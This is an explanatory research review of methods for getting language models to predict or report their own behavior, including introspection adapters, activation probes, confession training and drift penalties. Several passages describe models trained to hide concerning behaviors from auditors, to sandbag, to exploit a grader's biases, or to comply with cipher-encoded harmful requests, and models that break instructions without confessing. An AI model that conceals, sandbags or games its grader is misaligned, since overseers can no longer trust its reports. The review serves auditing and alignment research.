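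Researchers who want to know whether a model *can* learn about itself have to train it, because an untrained model may fail only for lack of practice. Changes that the training causes in the model's behavior matter less for this purpose, as long as the researchers measure them and include a comparison model trained on the same data.

Questions about a model's suffering or preferences are the hardest case, because nobody can check the answers and an untrained model may be repeating what people have written about AI. Training the model on questions with checkable answers is a reasonable response, but the evidence so far gives little reason to expect that accuracy in predicting its next word, or the effect of a hint, will carry over to questions about suffering or preferences. Researchers who try this should record the model's answers before training, because they otherwise can't tell which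 reports are new.

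## Ways to train self-prediction without altering the behavior

The simplest way to keep the training from changing the model people use is to train a copy and leave the original in service. Low-rank adapters make this easy, because the developer can attach the adapter to ask for a prediction and detach it for everything else. With the adapter off, the model has exactly its original weights, so its behavior hasn't changed and the recorded labels are still correct.

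However, the model then answers with the adapter and behaves without it, which breaks Blandfort and Pawar's assumption that the same configuration does both. If the business model approves 60% of plans without the adapter and 75% with it, a prediction of 75% describes the version that isn't used to approve plans. The developer should therefore grade the predictions against the original record of behavior without the adapter.

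Predictions that track the trained model's drifted behavior are useful when that model is deployed, but they are a fault in this design. The small adapters that Guo and colleagues tested would suit it better than large ones, because their predictions did not follow the drift. Gemma's predictions of its yes-bias would also have worked well, since they closely fit the original model's gaps on either reading of Blandfort and Pawar's table.

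### Adapters that describe how finetuning changed a model

An *introspection adapter* is a single removable adapter that makes many finetuned versions of the same base model describe what they learned. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) built its forerunner in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. They finetuned thousands of versions of a base model, each to bring up a different topic, such as the NBA, whenever a message began with a secret code. They then trained one adapter on 4,660 of these versions to answer "What topic were you trained on?" and tested it on 100 others.

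Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it on a five-point scale of similarity to the true topic. But the adapter scored 1.25 on versions trained on news stories, where the task was to name the headline. Another adapter, trained to report the secret code instead of the topic, failed on all 100 test versions of each of five base models.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used a larger model and more varied behaviors. They made nearly 700 finetuned models in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. One model introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another downplayed fire risks. If M is the base model, Δᵢ the finetuning that implants behavior i, and A the introspection adapter, training lowers

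−log p(y | q; M + Δᵢ + A),

where q is a general question about the model's habits and y is a true description of behavior i. M and Δᵢ stay frozen, and only A changes. A second stage trains A to prefer accurate descriptions to inaccurate ones.

The main test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that were each trained to have one of 14 concerning behaviors and then trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any guess was right. It succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter gave a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

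Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models trained to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter's reports revealed this compliance at least once for seven of the nine models but never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned 52 habits that exploit the biases of an automated grader. Its answers revealed 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but never stated the goal behind them.

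False reports are the main weakness. On two models trained to sandbag, 33.0% of the answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% on models with other faults. If one model in 20 sandbags, a single such claim raises the probability that a given model is sandbagging from 5% to only about 10%. The details were also unreliable, since the answers tended to name subjects and passwords like those in the adapter's training data.

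The adapter produced even more fabricated claims when Shenoy and colleagues attached it to the base model itself. This matters for self-prediction because a developer often wants to know about habits a model has always had. When a behavior was already present in the model they used to train the adapter, 8% to 10% of answers mentioned it, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the behavior afterward.

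### Changes that nobody intended

An implanted behavior is usually distinctive, whereas the side effects of ordinary finetuning may be subtle. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 finetuned models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and compared each with its base model on 1,523 safety test prompts in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category.

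They tested a standard introspection adapter and a new *delta-aware* one, which receives the base model's activity and the change due to finetuning as separate inputs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for finetuned models not in the training set. The constant guess is always the most common answer in the training data, and the probe is a separate classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

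| Base model and categories | Constant guess | Asking without an adapter | Probe | Standard adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | 64.6 | 12.9 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | 53.7 | 29.4 | 50.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, new categories | 48.4 | 22.3 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B, new categories | 51.0 | 31.8 | 47.1 | 43.6 | 51.9 |

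The delta-aware adapter beat the constant guess in all four rows, by 1 to 8 points, while the standard adapter beat it in only one. Accuracy favors the constant guess, which never detects the less common kinds of change. On a score that weights the three answers equally, the standard adapter reached 60.7 for Qwen in familiar categories, compared with 26.2 for the constant guess. But for Gemma in new categories, the delta-aware adapter scored 26.3, compared with 22.5 for the constant guess, so it had learned little that generalized.

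The adapters also wrote reports of 200 to 300 words, which scored better than the unaided models' reports in all six comparisons. But the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the reference reports and graded the results, so some of the gain may come from the adapters learning Luna's style.

### Whether the answer is still the model's own report

Every finetuned model uses the same adapter, so any systematic difference between their reports must come from the models. Shenoy and colleagues found that even one fixed vector, added at a single layer of Qwen3-14B, raised the rate of correct descriptions to about 2.4 times the baseline. They conclude that adapters mostly draw out information the model already holds. They leave for future tests the question of whether this is introspection in the strict sense used by Binder and colleagues.

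An adapter might also work like an outside instrument that reads the finetuned model's activity and describes it in the first person. The delta-aware adapter is closer to this. In a normal finetuned model, each adapted layer outputs h + Δh, where h comes from the base weights and Δh from the finetuning. With the delta-aware adapter attached, the layer outputs h + g(h, Δh), where g is a learned function, so Δh affects the output only through g. The system that answers therefore differs from both the base model and the finetuned one. Its reports may still be accurate enough for an audit, but they don't show that the finetuned model has self-knowledge.

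*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes a way to make a model's reports depend on its internal state. During training, the experimenters overwrite an internal value with a random number and train the model to report that number. Because the number is random, the model can't infer it from the text and has to use the internal value. Nobody seems to have applied this to questions about how often a model flatters users or approves bad plans, where no single internal value holds the answer.

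### Probes on internal activations

A probe can predict a model's behavior without being attached to the model. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) recorded the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probe takes these activations as a list of numbers, h, computes a score for each possible outcome as Wh + b, and converts the scores to probabilities. Training changes only W and b, not Llama's weights.

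In the main experiment, Llama reasoned in writing before choosing an answer, and the probe predicted the eventual choice. The probe made a prediction only when its confidence exceeded a threshold, and otherwise Llama continued as usual. Ashok and May set the threshold so that at least 90% of the confident predictions were right on a separate set of examples. They describe this as a provable bound on the error, assuming new prompts resemble those examples. Accuracy still fell as low as 84% on one task, which was predicting whether Llama would follow a required data format.

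Using the probe's prediction in place of Llama's answer whenever the probe was confident reduced computation by an average of 65% across 27 datasets and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The probes could also predict refusals. On a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, they were confident on 83% of the prompts and right more than 90% of the time. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* reports that a warning system built on the probes reduced jailbreaking, in which a prompt gets past a model's safeguards, by 91%.

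Despite the paper's title, a separate classifier makes these predictions, and the model is never asked about its behavior. The probes show that information about the coming response exists inside the model, but not that the model could use it to answer questions about itself.

Each behavior also needs its own probe, although fewer than a thousand labelled examples are often enough. The probes did worse when Llama's outputs were longer, and they couldn't predict whether an answer would be wrong, because that depends on facts the model lacks. If a developer later finetunes the model, its activations change, and the old threshold may no longer give 90% accuracy.

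A probe predicts one response at a time, so estimating a rate requires running it on many prompts. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a separate forecaster to estimate, from a single observed run, how consistent repeated runs would be and how much the behavior would change if the input changed. Repeated runs are needed only to label the forecaster's training data.

Reading activations doesn't always help with prediction. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's activations in words and asked it to predict whether particular prompt edits would change that model's behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the relevant feature and the behavior, but one tool explicitly connected the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior. Unlike Ashok and May's probes, these tools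 were not trained on the outcomes being predicted.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the report

Adapters and probes leave the original weights unchanged. A developer who wants a single model to both act and predict its own actions has to train shared weights, and can only limit what the training rewards. A reward for agreement between the two pushes the behavior toward the prediction only if the developer applies it to the behavior, so the developer can apply it to the prediction alone.

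OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* on request after answering a user. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether the answer followed them, and notes any doubts. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep the reward it earned by misbehaving.

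In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. If that is a share of all cases, the confession rate depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 91% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, but only 56% if it misbehaved in a tenth.

A confession is easier than a prediction because it concerns an answer that is already in the conversation. But separate rewards could also work for self-prediction, with one for the response to the business plan and another for predicting that response. Predictions would also be easier to grade than confessions, because the developer can check them by running the model. OpenAI's grader often has no independent record of whether the model complied, so OpenAI relies on honesty being easier for the model than inventing a convincing story. A commenter in *being honest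 in confessions is the path of least resistance*, an online discussion of the method, accepts this for current models but doubts that it will hold for long, because checking a claim that nothing is wrong can be as hard as checking the answer itself.

There is little evidence on whether confession training changes the answers. In one experiment, OpenAI rewarded the model's answers using a weak grader that the model could exploit. The answers got worse by a stronger grader's standard, while the confessions became more accurate. The weak grader's rewards are enough to explain the decline in the answers. OpenAI trained a control model without confessions, which is the right comparison, but its announcement gives no figures on how the two models' answers differed.

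Separate rewards also can't stop prediction training from changing the behavior through shared weights. Suppose the business model's prediction is 80 + u + v percent and its approval rate is 60 + u percent, where u stands for weights that affect both and v for weights that affect only the prediction. Both u and v start at zero. Training only the prediction, with a label of 60, lowers u and v equally until each reaches −10. The prediction then matches the label, but the approval rate has dropped to 50%, even though no reward or loss was applied to it. This is one way to get the half-speed change in the earlier example.

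### Penalties and recorded responses

A penalty on drift counters this directly. In the example, training could minimize (prediction − 60)² + λu², where λ is the weight of the penalty. For any λ above zero, the best solution is u = 0 and v = −20, which corrects the prediction and leaves the approval rate at 60%. But if the model could change its prediction only through u, the best solution with λ = 1 would be u = −10. The prediction would still be wrong, at 70%, and the approval rate would still fall to 50%. A penalty therefore works well only if the model can change its predictions without using the weights that determine its behavior.

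Real models seem largely able to do this. Guo and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues used penalties that preserved most of the behavior while the models learned to predict it. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* adjusts the penalty's weight for every batch to keep the drift near a chosen level.

Even a small budget can permit a dangerous change if the behavior is rare. For a yes-or-no behavior whose rate changes from p₀ to p, the Kullback–Leibler penalty that Guo and colleagues used equals

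p₀ ln(p₀/p) + (1 − p₀) ln((1 − p₀)/(1 − p)).

The penalty is 0.054 if the approval rate rises from 60% to 75%, but only 0.007 if the rate of dangerous medical advice falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. Training could therefore hide nine tenths of the dangerous replies with about an eighth of the penalty for the change in approval rate. The penalty also covers only the kinds of prompt that the developer includes.

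Another option is to mix the original model's recorded responses into the training data, so that the model keeps training on its old behavior while it learns to predict it. Nobody seems to have published a test of this for self-prediction. If the model approves a plan 60% of the time, responses recorded at temperature 0, as Binder and colleagues' were, would contain only approvals, and training on them would push the model toward approving every time. It is better to record several responses at temperature 1, which preserve the original proportions on average.

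Research on *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general, offers some evidence on both methods. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that a divergence penalty removed about 95% of the general misbehavior and added little overhead to training. However, the penalty also prevented the model from learning tasks that required it to reason very differently from usual. Self-prediction probably requires a smaller change than those tasks. The paper concludes that mixing in carefully selected safety data is currently the best defense, but data that protects against misbehavior may not preserve a model's ordinary habits, which include its faults.

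### How the designs compare

| Design | Protection of behavior | Kind of evidence it gives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable adapter | Complete while the adapter is off | Statements from an altered copy, with many false reports in tests so far | Hundreds of finetuned models for an introspection adapter, then cheap to reuse |
| Probe | Complete, since the model's weights don't change | An outside classifier's prediction for one prompt | Often under 1,000 labelled examples per behavior, plus access to activations |
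| Separate rewards | Removes the incentive to change, but not effects through shared weights | The model's own report | Reinforcement learning with a second grader |
| Penalty on drift | Partial, and weak for rare behaviors and untested kinds of prompt | The trained model's own predictions, which need checking against its new behavior | Small addition to ordinary finetuning |
| Recorded responses | Untested for self-prediction | The trained model's own predictions | Sampling and training on extra responses |
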